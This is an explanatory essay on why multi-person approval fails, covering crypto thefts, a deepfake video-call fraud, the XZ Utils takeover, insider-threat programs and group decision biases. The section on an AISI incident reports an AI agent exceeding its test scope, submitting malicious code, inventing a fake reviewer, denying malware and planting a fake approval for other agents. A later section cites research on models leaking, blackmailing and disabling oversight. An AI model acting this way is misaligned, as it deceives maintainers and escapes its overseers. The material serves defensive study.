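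Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could authorize changes to the platform's most important settings. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026), the attackers tricked members into signing transactions that looked routine but contained hidden permissions. The signatures did not expire, so the attackers could save them for later. On April 1 the attackers used the signatures to make a nearly worthless token, which they had created, count as valuable collateral. They also raised the withdrawal limits, then emptied the accounts in about 12 minutes.

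Five days earlier, Drift had reorganized the council and removed the mandatory delay between an approval and its effect. That delay would have given the signers, or anyone else watching the platform, time to notice changes that nobody remembered agreeing to, though it would not have corrected the signers' beliefs about the transactions.

Less is known about what Drift's signers saw than about what Bybit's signers saw. In its first statement, quoted in The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack*, the company blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". An unauthorized approval might mean that an attacker took over a signer's device and signed without them, in which case that signer was never deceived about the transaction. Drift later investigated and found several ways the attackers might have infected staff devices.

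The Drift attackers also used false identities. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) describes a supposed trading firm whose representatives approached Drift staff at a conference about six months before the theft. They knew the business well and had work histories that held up when checked. They met Drift staff again at conferences in several countries and put $1 million of their own money into the platform. Drift says these representatives were not North Korean, although investigators suspect North Korea of organizing the theft. Michael Barnhart, an expert on North Korean hacking, said people close to the investigation thought two of the three front men didn't know what they were part of.

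A much larger theft that October seems to have worked differently. Thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, which *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) describes as the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They fooled an engineer with a fake job interview. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they then used stolen credentials and the company's internal signing service to move the money. The article doesn't mention any approver who misread a request, so unless later findings change this, the theft is better evidence about stolen access than about deceived approvers.

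### A video call with invented colleagues

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and several other colleagues appeared. They looked and sounded right, so the employee stopped doubting the request.

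An Arup employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), after a video call in which every other participant was fake. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police believed that the scammers had prepared the video in advance from recordings of the people they impersonated. The fake participants asked the employee for a self-introduction and gave instructions, but there was little real conversation. The police described the case in February 2024 without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

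Public accounts of the Arup fraud describe one deceived employee and don't say whether anyone else had to approve the payments, so the case is not a proven failure of multi-party authorization. It does show how a scammer can create the impression that other people have already checked a request. The employee rightly distrusted the message at first, but was apparently reassured by seeing several colleagues on the call treat the transaction as normal. A second real employee on the call would have seen the same thing and might have been reassured too.

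### Impatient users press the maintainer of XZ Utils

Lasse Collin maintained the compression tool XZ Utils, which most versions of Linux include. He was unpaid and did most of the work himself. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

The following spring, two apparent users called Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly. Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby, but said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else.

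Collin saw users losing patience and a capable volunteer offering to help. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version that contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it the next month while investigating why logins on his machine were taking half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version.

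Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The link to Kumar and Ens is inferred, but it is plausible because the two had almost no other presence online and disappeared once Jia Tan had a larger role. They may have been invented to help Jia Tan gain that role, perhaps by whoever was behind Jia Tan.

Pressure from Kumar and Ens helped persuade Collin to appoint a new approver, though they never asked him to approve malicious code. The new approver could then release code without needing to deceive Collin about each change. A project that requires two maintainers to approve every release can still fail this way if an attacker controls who becomes a maintainer.

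### An AI agent invents a reviewer

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had used similar tactics on a real software project. The agent was taking a cybersecurity test in which models attack a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

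That agent found an open-source project on GitHub, apparently mistook it for part of the test, and submitted malicious code. The project's maintainers saw a proposed fix for a crash, from a contributor who claimed to have checked it. They also received emails from people who did not exist. In an excerpt from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), another user warned publicly that the code contained malware, and the contributor denied it. A second account then claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the contributor thanked it for "the independent verification".

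The agent controlled both accounts. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would not look coordinated. It also left a fake bot message for other AI agents, saying that the change had been approved and only needed merging. An agent that trusted the message might have treated the review as finished.

The maintainer rejected the code. GitHub would not have counted the fake reviewer toward any required number of approvals, because those must come from people with permission to change the project. But the second account gave the agent a way to pressure someone who did have permission.

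AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people or to avoid deception. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended scope. But AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

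AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and says the evidence so far is mixed. This matters for judging the agent, since lying to a character in an exercise is different from lying to a person, but the maintainer faced the same false identities either way.

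The XZ Utils campaign lasted more than two years, while the timeline of the agent's main effort covers about 35 hours. The agent's attempt was cruder and failed, but its speed suggests that an attacker may soon be able to invent supporters for many projects at once, without spending years on each.

### Showing approvers what will happen

Bybit's signers needed a description of the transaction that didn't come through the compromised web page. An independent display generates one from the action the system will carry out, using software the requester can't alter. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of an AI assistant that asks to email a report to its user's boss but adds a hidden copy to an outsider. The assistant's summary mentions only the boss, but an independent display lists both recipients because it reads them from the email itself.

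An October 2026 experiment used 15 AI models as approvers and had no human participants. A trusted display raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless near misses, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

European payment rules apply this idea to remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee while approving, and the approval code works only for that combination, so it becomes invalid if a thief changes either one afterward.

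The display also has to be readable. Cyfrin, a company that audits cryptocurrency software, says Drift's separate signing devices made no difference because the signers could not verify what they were signing. It recommends new technical standards to make transactions readable. A useful display would have shown Bybit's signers, in ordinary words, that signing would hand over control of the wallet.

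If every approver uses the same trusted display, an attacker has a strong reason to compromise it. An institution can make the attack harder by having one approver check the action on a different computer with software from a different supplier. It can also require a delay like the one Drift removed, so that an action all the approvers mistakenly approve doesn't take effect immediately.

Even a perfect display would not have stopped the Arup fraud, because the employee could presumably see the amounts and account numbers but was wrong about who had asked for the payments. Collin also knew he was giving Jia Tan the right to publish new versions.

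### Checking who is asking

A callback, like the ones banks make before large payments, would probably have exposed the Arup fraud. The employee could have phoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory instead of relying on the video link that came with the request.

AI systems can also mistakenly check a request through a channel the scammer may control. Kodathala and colleagues describe a test in which two AI agents correctly distrusted a suspicious email, then tried to verify their owner by messaging an account that might have been compromised too. In another case from the same test, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and the person who had requested the reset gave both answers.

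Scammers often ask for secrecy, which discourages employees from calling to verify the request. A company can require a callback for every large payment, including confidential ones, and make clear that no executive may waive it. The call is then routine, so the employee doesn't have to accuse the boss of being an impostor.

Verifying that each account belongs to a real and distinct person would have exposed the AI agent's two accounts, and perhaps Jia Tan's supporters. Banks and AI companies can do this for their own staff fairly easily, by issuing each person a credential and accepting approvals only from people on a fixed list. Volunteer software projects would find it much harder, because they have little means of checking documents and some good contributors have sound reasons to keep their real names private. A maintainer can still ignore praise or complaints from accounts with no history,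 and can ask a long-standing contributor to confirm any decision to appoint someone new.

The people who befriended Drift's staff might have passed an identity check, because they were real people who turned up in person and their professional backgrounds held up. Checking their passports would not have revealed who was directing them, and if Barnhart's sources are right, two of them may not have known themselves. An institution that wants independent approvers therefore has to check their identities and also ask who introduced them, who pays them and where they get their information.

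## Can insider-threat programs spot a person who has been persuaded?

Governments already look into the income and contacts of their most trusted staff. An insider-threat program combines vetting, monitoring and reporting to find people who may misuse their access. It has a fair chance of catching someone who is deep in debt, drinks on duty or copies files at night, but is much less likely to detect a reliable employee who has sincerely changed their mind about what is right.

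### What the programs do

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense sets out the rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022), which ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) still treats as current. A certifying official decides whether each candidate is fit for the work after reviewing a background investigation and the personnel file, getting advice from medical staff who have screened the candidate's health records, and interviewing the candidate in person. Everyone takes drug tests, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests.

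Vetting continues after the candidate starts work. The certifying official must observe members often, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. If the official doubts a member's reliability, he can suspend the member for up to three months at first, or begin to revoke the certification. A second official reviews the revocation.

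Sometimes an official certifies a person provisionally because the latest investigation isn't finished. The manual forbids putting two such people on the same two-person team. This makes it more likely that each team has at least one trustworthy member.

The federal program is broader and relies more on data. President Obama's 2011 Executive Order 13587 requires every agency that uses classified computer networks to have an insider-threat program. The order and the minimum standards that followed in 2012 appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Program staff combine records that separate offices used to hold, including foreign travel, financial disclosures, disciplinary files and printer logs. Software looks for unusual behavior on classified networks. Employees with clearances sign an agreement allowing the agency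 to monitor their activity, and learn each year how to recognize and report a colleague who may be a threat. If something looks wrong, program staff open an inquiry and can refer the case to investigators.

The federal policy defines an insider threat as harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so in principle it covers someone manipulated by an outsider. Guidance for other organizations is starting to address manipulation too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, and the new material includes AI used to manipulate or deceive staff (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*).

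### Hanssen and Ivins

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures from many fields as lessons for people who guard nuclear materials. Two of their cases, Robert Hanssen and Bruce Ivins, show that an institution can have warnings about an insider and still do nothing.

Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, the part of the bureau that catches spies. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he began in 1979, three years after joining the FBI, and continued on and off until his arrest in February 2001.

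Lichtblau's *F.B.I. Failed to Act on Spy Despite Signals, Report Says* reports that FBI officials knew from the mid-1980s that Hanssen mishandled classified data. In 1987 he disclosed secrets to a Soviet defector he was questioning. Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier* says that colleagues tried informally to restrict his access, but nobody wrote anything down or took formal action. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported him in 1990. In 25 years Hanssen never took a polygraph, and the FBI examined his finances only once, although Moscow paid him $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

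Part of the explanation is that security work did little for an agent's career. Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) quotes an official commission's finding that the bureau often gave security to agents as a side duty, which they "eagerly relinquish" to return to criminal cases. The lack of written records also made it harder to connect one incident with the next. Bunn and Sagan emphasize that Hanssen knew the system he was evading. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation, and he avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph.

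Ivins was a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and some people still doubt that he did it.

A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed Ivins's records on a judge's order. Lawfare reports that the panel found his "decades-long history of mental problems" should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. Ivins had left his illness off medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behavior, some of which people around him dismissed as eccentricity. Good Morning America quotes the panel's conclusion that the information was readily available in his medical record "had it been pursued". The Army told CBS News that it granted him a clearance in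 September 2004, three years after the attacks. It did not revoke his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters until November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house.

Bunn and Sagan think Ivins probably did not mean to kill anyone and mainly wanted to revive interest in the danger of anthrax, which would also have helped his vaccine work. According to The Washington Times (2011), the panel put more weight on revenge and a desire for personal and career validation. If Bunn and Sagan are right, a search for disloyalty would have found nothing, because Ivins had no sympathy for al-Qaeda or any other enemy. They warn that screening for loyalty will miss people who act on "a distorted vision of the public good", and many persuaded insiders would fit that description.

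The panel knew whom to examine and had court-ordered access to his psychiatric records, advantages the Army lacked in 2001. Its members also rejected the idea of a typical bioterrorist whom employers could screen for, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Many people have a history of mental illness, and almost none of them attack anyone.

### Most alerts would be wrong

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of employees who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97% had already worried a supervisor or coworker. The study began with known saboteurs, so we can't tell from the figure how many harmless employees caused the same worries, and it isn't enough to show that better reporting would catch nearly all saboteurs.

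Suppose an institution has 10,000 staff, and someone has persuaded 5 of them to help with a harmful act. Its insider-threat program flags 90% of persuaded people and 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 4.5 of the 5 (0.9 × 5) and about 200 of the other 9,995 (0.02 × 9,995). Only about 2% of these roughly 204 alerts will identify a persuaded person.

The table shows how the result changes with each assumption.

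| Assumptions, for 10,000 staff | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 persuaded, 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| The same, but 20% detection | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| The same as the first row, but 0.2% false alarms | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| 500 persuaded, 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 450 | 190 | 70% |

An alert in the first row still raises the chance that an employee has been persuaded, from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 45. That may justify a discreet look at what the employee has been doing, but it is far too weak a basis for dismissing anyone. If each inquiry took five hours, 204 of them would take about 1,000 hours. A large institution could manage that once a year but would struggle if the software produced a new batch every week.

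Staff may stop checking alarms if too many are false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores weapons-grade uranium, and hammered on the wall of the storage building. They had set off several alarms. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of investigating them.

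The 90% detection rate is optimistic. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report on using AI to monitor staff at nuclear facilities, lists scarce data among the main difficulties. Few cases of persuaded insiders are known, so nobody can say with confidence what share of them a program would catch.

The last row is too encouraging because it assumes that detection stays at 90% when 500 people have been persuaded. Much monitoring works by detecting behavior that differs from normal. If one engineer in twenty holds the same new opinion, that opinion will seem less unusual, both in the monitoring data and to colleagues who might have reported it.

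### Signs that a persuaded person might still show

The nuclear manual's list of concerns includes debt, unexplained wealth, crime, drugs, alcohol, dishonesty and emotional instability. A sincerely persuaded person may have none of these problems. They have no unexplained wealth because nobody has paid them, and they may have no foreign contacts if the argument came from a colleague or a chatbot. In the sabotage study, 92% of the cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a demotion or a dispute, but a persuaded person may love the job and believe that the act serves the job's purpose. In a polygraph examination, they can truthfully deny working for a foreign power.

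Background checks are also too infrequent, because investigators repeat them every five years and someone might change their mind about a particular decision in a week.

Coercion can defeat vetting just as quickly. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of joining the plot, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check can stop people from trying to protect their families.

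Some people who adopt dangerous beliefs are open about them. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His written evaluations stayed positive. Removing him would have been slow and difficult, his colleagues knew he would soon transfer to another base, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look discriminatory.

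Hasan's statements were alarming in themselves, but an engineer who says that a safety check is unnecessary is having an ordinary argument at work. The engineer's next actions may be more revealing, such as asking for access the job doesn't require, pushing for a decision before a skeptical colleague returns from leave, or objecting to anyone else reviewing the request. They might also suddenly support something they had long opposed, without being able to point to a new fact. These signs are plausible but untested, and people who are just busy or stubborn will show some of them too.

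Colleagues who heard the same argument and rejected it may be a better source. If an outsider approaches ten employees and persuades two, the other eight can report the attempt. Federal staff already report foreign contacts, and an institution could also require staff to report any attempt, by a person or an AI system, to influence a pending approval from outside the normal process. The two who were persuaded may see nothing worth reporting, so detection depends on the others recognizing that a friendly conversation was part of a campaign.

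### Monitoring beliefs and conversations

An employer could look for persuasion more directly by reading employees' conversations with AI systems. If a chatbot had spent three weeks urging an approver to release a confidential file, the log would be far better evidence than a credit report. US agencies already have the right to monitor activity on their own networks.

But people also ask chatbots about their health, their marriages, their religion and whether to report their boss. Executive Order 13587 bars the bodies it created from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing. Analysts who read every conversation would find it hard to follow that rule, because an employee preparing a legitimate complaint may ask very similar questions to one being manipulated into a leak.

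Monitoring beliefs could also weaken the approval rule it is supposed to protect. An approver is useful because he might refuse, and people who refuse often hold unpopular opinions. The nuclear program already requires a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". There are good reasons for this requirement, but a manager could use a similar test to remove anyone who asks awkward questions. Harold Hering lost his place in missile training after asking about a president's sanity.

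The effect on morale is harder to estimate. Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are much more likely to become threats and much less likely to report anything suspicious, so monitoring that makes people resentful could backfire. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt and has a commercial interest in an alternative, says "fear-based monitoring" has failed to change behavior (SecureWorld, *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, 2026). Employees can also avoid monitoring by using their own phones, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Even people who have done nothing wrong may conceal a problem if they could lose their job for disclosing it.

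Limited monitoring seems easier to defend. An institution could review only those conversations on its own AI systems that concern an action awaiting approval and involve someone who can approve it. It could give the logs to a team outside the employee's chain of command and delete them once the action is complete. This would miss persuasion that happens at home, and it would still intrude on employees' privacy, though much less than searching everything they write for suspicious opinions.

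### AI systems as insiders

An institution can also investigate the AI system that might be doing the persuading. In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network proposed treating misaligned AI systems as an insider risk. Misaligned systems pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that an insider needs only authorized access and the ability to do harm with it, and that some AI systems now have both. The US military uses AI models on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil service.

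In research settings, models have tried to leak information, blackmail people, sabotage tasks, copy themselves elsewhere and switch off oversight. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean models will do the same in ordinary use. They worry that most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so a program could follow every rule without ever examining the AI system. CISA's new guide leaves the same gap, according to SecureWorld, because it covers AI used against employees but not AI systems with their own access.

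Pistillo and colleagues propose that agencies test each model under conditions that resemble its actual job, including opportunities to misuse its access. Agencies would also monitor the model continuously and block harmful actions. Additional controls would prevent serious damage even if the model passed the tests and evaded the monitoring. Agencies would decide in advance what behavior disqualifies a model, then cut off its access and hold a formal review if it behaves that way.

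The proposal would apply rules like those for nuclear personnel to AI systems, and some would be easier to apply to software. An agency can test a model with the same temptation thousands of times, which it can't do with a missile officer. It can also record everything the model writes, although the record will include whatever employees wrote to it.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. When an agency suspends one officer, a colleague can take over the shift. If it suspends a model that a million people use, it may have to halt a lot of work, so officials will be tempted to explain away a warning, as Hanssen's and Ivins's superiors did. The same flaw may also affect every copy of the model, whereas an officer's drinking problem isn't shared by everyone with the same training.

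The proposal's list of dangerous behaviors includes blackmail and lying but leaves out persuading staff with sincere-sounding arguments. An agency that adopted the proposal could add a test for this. For example, it could give a model a goal that requires a human's approval, have a tester play a reluctant approver, and see whether the model accepts a refusal or keeps pressing. If it keeps pressing, the agency learns that the model might do the same with any of its staff, without having to guess which of 10,000 employees has changed their mind.

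## Why do second approvers and committees agree too easily?

If an institution fails to notice that someone has manipulated an employee, it depends on the second approver to refuse the request. But even without a bribe, a threat or a forged document, people check less carefully when they know a colleague is checking too, and committee members who talk before they decide often agree for poor reasons.

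### Two checkers may find no more than one

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether it affects safety checks. In two experiments, people had to check an automated system for failures while doing other tasks, either alone or sharing the checking with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team's result to count, and the rest expected individual feedback afterward.

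People who shared the work and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. When Cymek combined the partners' results, each pair still did no better than one person. But people who expected individual feedback checked about as well as those working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

Reduced effort can cancel most of the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone working alone catches 80% of errors. Two people who both kept that up, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would together miss only 4%. If each caught only 60%, they would together miss 16%, hardly better than the 20% that one careful person misses.

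Hospitals offer evidence from real work, because many require two nurses to check a child's medicine before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

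Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But 92.5% were "primed" checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. For example, a nurse might say what dose she had calculated before asking a colleague to work it out. Only 36, or 1%, were independent.

The required double-checks had no statistically significant link to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

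For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one for 416 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention when they have asked for help because something worries them. But the study was not randomized, and the nurses who asked may have been more careful to begin with. There were also too few independent checks for Westbrook and colleagues to establish how well such checks work.

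Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, still consider the evidence insufficient to show that two nurses make fewer errors than one. They note that each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of drug safety, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. A hospital that records only the two nurses' names can't tell incomplete checks from thorough ones.

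### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and their pilots did not know friendly helicopters were in the area. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US General Accounting Office, explains that each pilot flew past the helicopters once, at a speed and distance that made it unlikely he could see their markings.

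The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, mistook the two helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm this, and May replied, "Tally two," which Wickson took as confirmation. May later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. In an opinion that GAO reprints, the head of the accident investigation found that May had not identified them as Hinds, had not told Wickson so, and had let the attack continue.

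May was a senior supervisor and instructor, which gave Wickson a reason to trust his answer. May may also have relied on Wickson, who had already said what the helicopters were. But another officer who examined the charges against May thought that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May replied, and that this would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The pilots' accounts are hard to weigh because both men gave them while under investigation.

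Leveson, Allen and Storey point out in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that Wickson did not question the vague reply. They also blame a policy of keeping radio messages short, which made pilots reluctant to clear up possible misunderstandings.

A request to confirm an identification is much like a primed check, because the second person already knows what answer to expect. If Wickson had asked May what kind of helicopters he saw, May would have had to identify them himself or admit that he couldn't.

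### Nuclear warheads leave Minot unnoticed

In August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Everyone involved thought the missiles had no warheads. Staff had changed the plan for which missiles to move, but the crews' daily documents still listed the original ones, which nobody had prepared for the flight.

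Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage building had to check every missile, and then the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew each had to check again. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the first crew did not check properly and the other three groups did not follow the procedure at all.

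Crews had weakened the process over the years to save time. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but the towing crew began hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. Some crews did not think that "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group that took charge of bomber weapons to sign for them by serial number. Minot had once used cones and several placards to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper.

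The Defense Science Board suggests that the crews may have skipped checks because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. Each group may also have assumed that an earlier one had looked, a danger Scott Sagan emphasizes in his work on redundancy. The towing crew at Barksdale found the warheads without special information, by carrying out the required check that four groups at Minot had skipped or done badly.

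### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to try to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had discussed the plan for weeks, but few had objected in the meetings.

The psychologist Irving Janis used this failure to develop his theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement more than a realistic view of the risks. This is more likely when the group is under stress, has little contact with outside critics and knows what its leader wants. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence as agreement and pressure anyone who objects.

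Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had written memos against the invasion but said little in the larger meetings. The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind. Janis called people who protect a leader from dissent "mindguards".

The Bay of Pigs fits Janis's theory well, but he chose cases he already knew had ended badly, and close-knit groups also make good decisions. Kennedy's advisers also had another reason to underestimate the danger, because they believed the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed. The mountains were about 80 miles away, beyond a swamp. Given that mistaken belief, even a group with no desire to please its leader might have approved the plan.

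Experiments have given only weak support to Janis's full theory of groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers tested two of its main ideas by having teams solve a problem under different kinds of leader. Teams whose leaders encouraged open discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but the closeness of the members made no difference. Later reviews also found little consistent effect of closeness, which Janis had put at the center of the theory, and few researchers have tested all his conditions together. The advice that leaders should not state their preference early has better support than the full theory.

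### What discussion leaves out

People who already lean the same way often become more extreme after talking to each other, which psychologists call group polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of Colorado residents discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Some groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. In anonymous answers afterward, the Boulder residents were more liberal than before and the Colorado Springs residents were more conservative. Disagreement within the groups also shrank.

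Committees agree too easily partly because members hear more arguments for the side they already favor. Members may also want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. If five engineers each think a safety check is probably unnecessary, an hour's discussion may leave all five certain that it is, even though nobody has learned anything new about the check.

Groups also tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. The full set of facts favored one candidate. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, 18% did, even though the four members had all the facts between them.

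One cause is that facts known to every member are more likely to come up in discussion than facts known to only one. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 – 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members may then repeat the shared fact and treat the repetition as further evidence. A 2012 analysis of 65 studies found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

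Institutions often choose approval board members from different departments for their separate knowledge. An accountant may be the only member who knows that a supplier recently changed its bank account, and the board could approve a payment to that supplier without hearing about the change.

### How a few votes start a cascade

A group can go wrong even if its members are all trying to get the right answer, reason correctly and have no desire to conform. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen through a cascade, in which later members follow earlier ones instead of their own information.

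Suppose a board of nine votes on a harmful request. Before reviewing it, each member thinks it is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Each then reviews it privately and has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. They vote aloud in turn, hearing the earlier votes but not the reasons for them.

The first member votes according to her own judgment. If the second member agrees with her, he votes the same way. If he disagrees, his judgment and hers cancel out because they are equally reliable, so he tosses a coin.

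If the first two members both vote to approve, the third should approve too, even if she privately thinks the request is harmful. The first vote cancels out her own judgment, and the second is still some evidence for approval, although it might have come from a coin toss. She should therefore put the chance that the request is harmless at about 57%. Since she would approve either way, her vote reveals nothing about what she privately thought, and the fourth member and everyone after are in the same position.

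After two votes, there are three possible results:

- Both members vote to reject, which starts a correct cascade. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 59.5%.
- Both vote to approve, which starts a wrong cascade. The chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 19.5%.
- They split, which has a 21% chance. The votes cancel out and the third member starts afresh.

A split only restarts the process, so the board's chance of eventually settling on the wrong answer is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. If the nine members instead voted secretly and independently, the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The public vote wastes most of the board's information because the first two or three members can decide the result.

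The same effect weakens an ordinary two-person rule. If two such approvers judge a harmful request separately, both will approve it 9% of the time. If the second knows that the first has approved, the figure rises to 19.5%. Real approvers also have reason to go along because most of the requests they see are harmless. The drawback of separate judgments is that each approver will also sometimes block a good request.

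In laboratory versions of this game, people tend to trust their own information more than the model predicts, so they sometimes break a cascade. Members can also stop one by explaining their votes. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if everyone can see the private evidence behind each earlier decision, enough contrary evidence will eventually change the group's behavior.

### One persuaded member can carry the board

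Suppose an outsider has persuaded the first speaker to approve the harmful request, and nobody else knows. The second member will follow her 65% of the time, because he has a 30% chance of misjudging the request himself and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to follow her. If he doesn't follow, the votes cancel out and the usual 25% risk applies to the rest of the board. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 74%.

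In a secret ballot, the same persuaded member would have only one vote out of nine. The table compares the two methods, with the persuaded members speaking first in the public vote.

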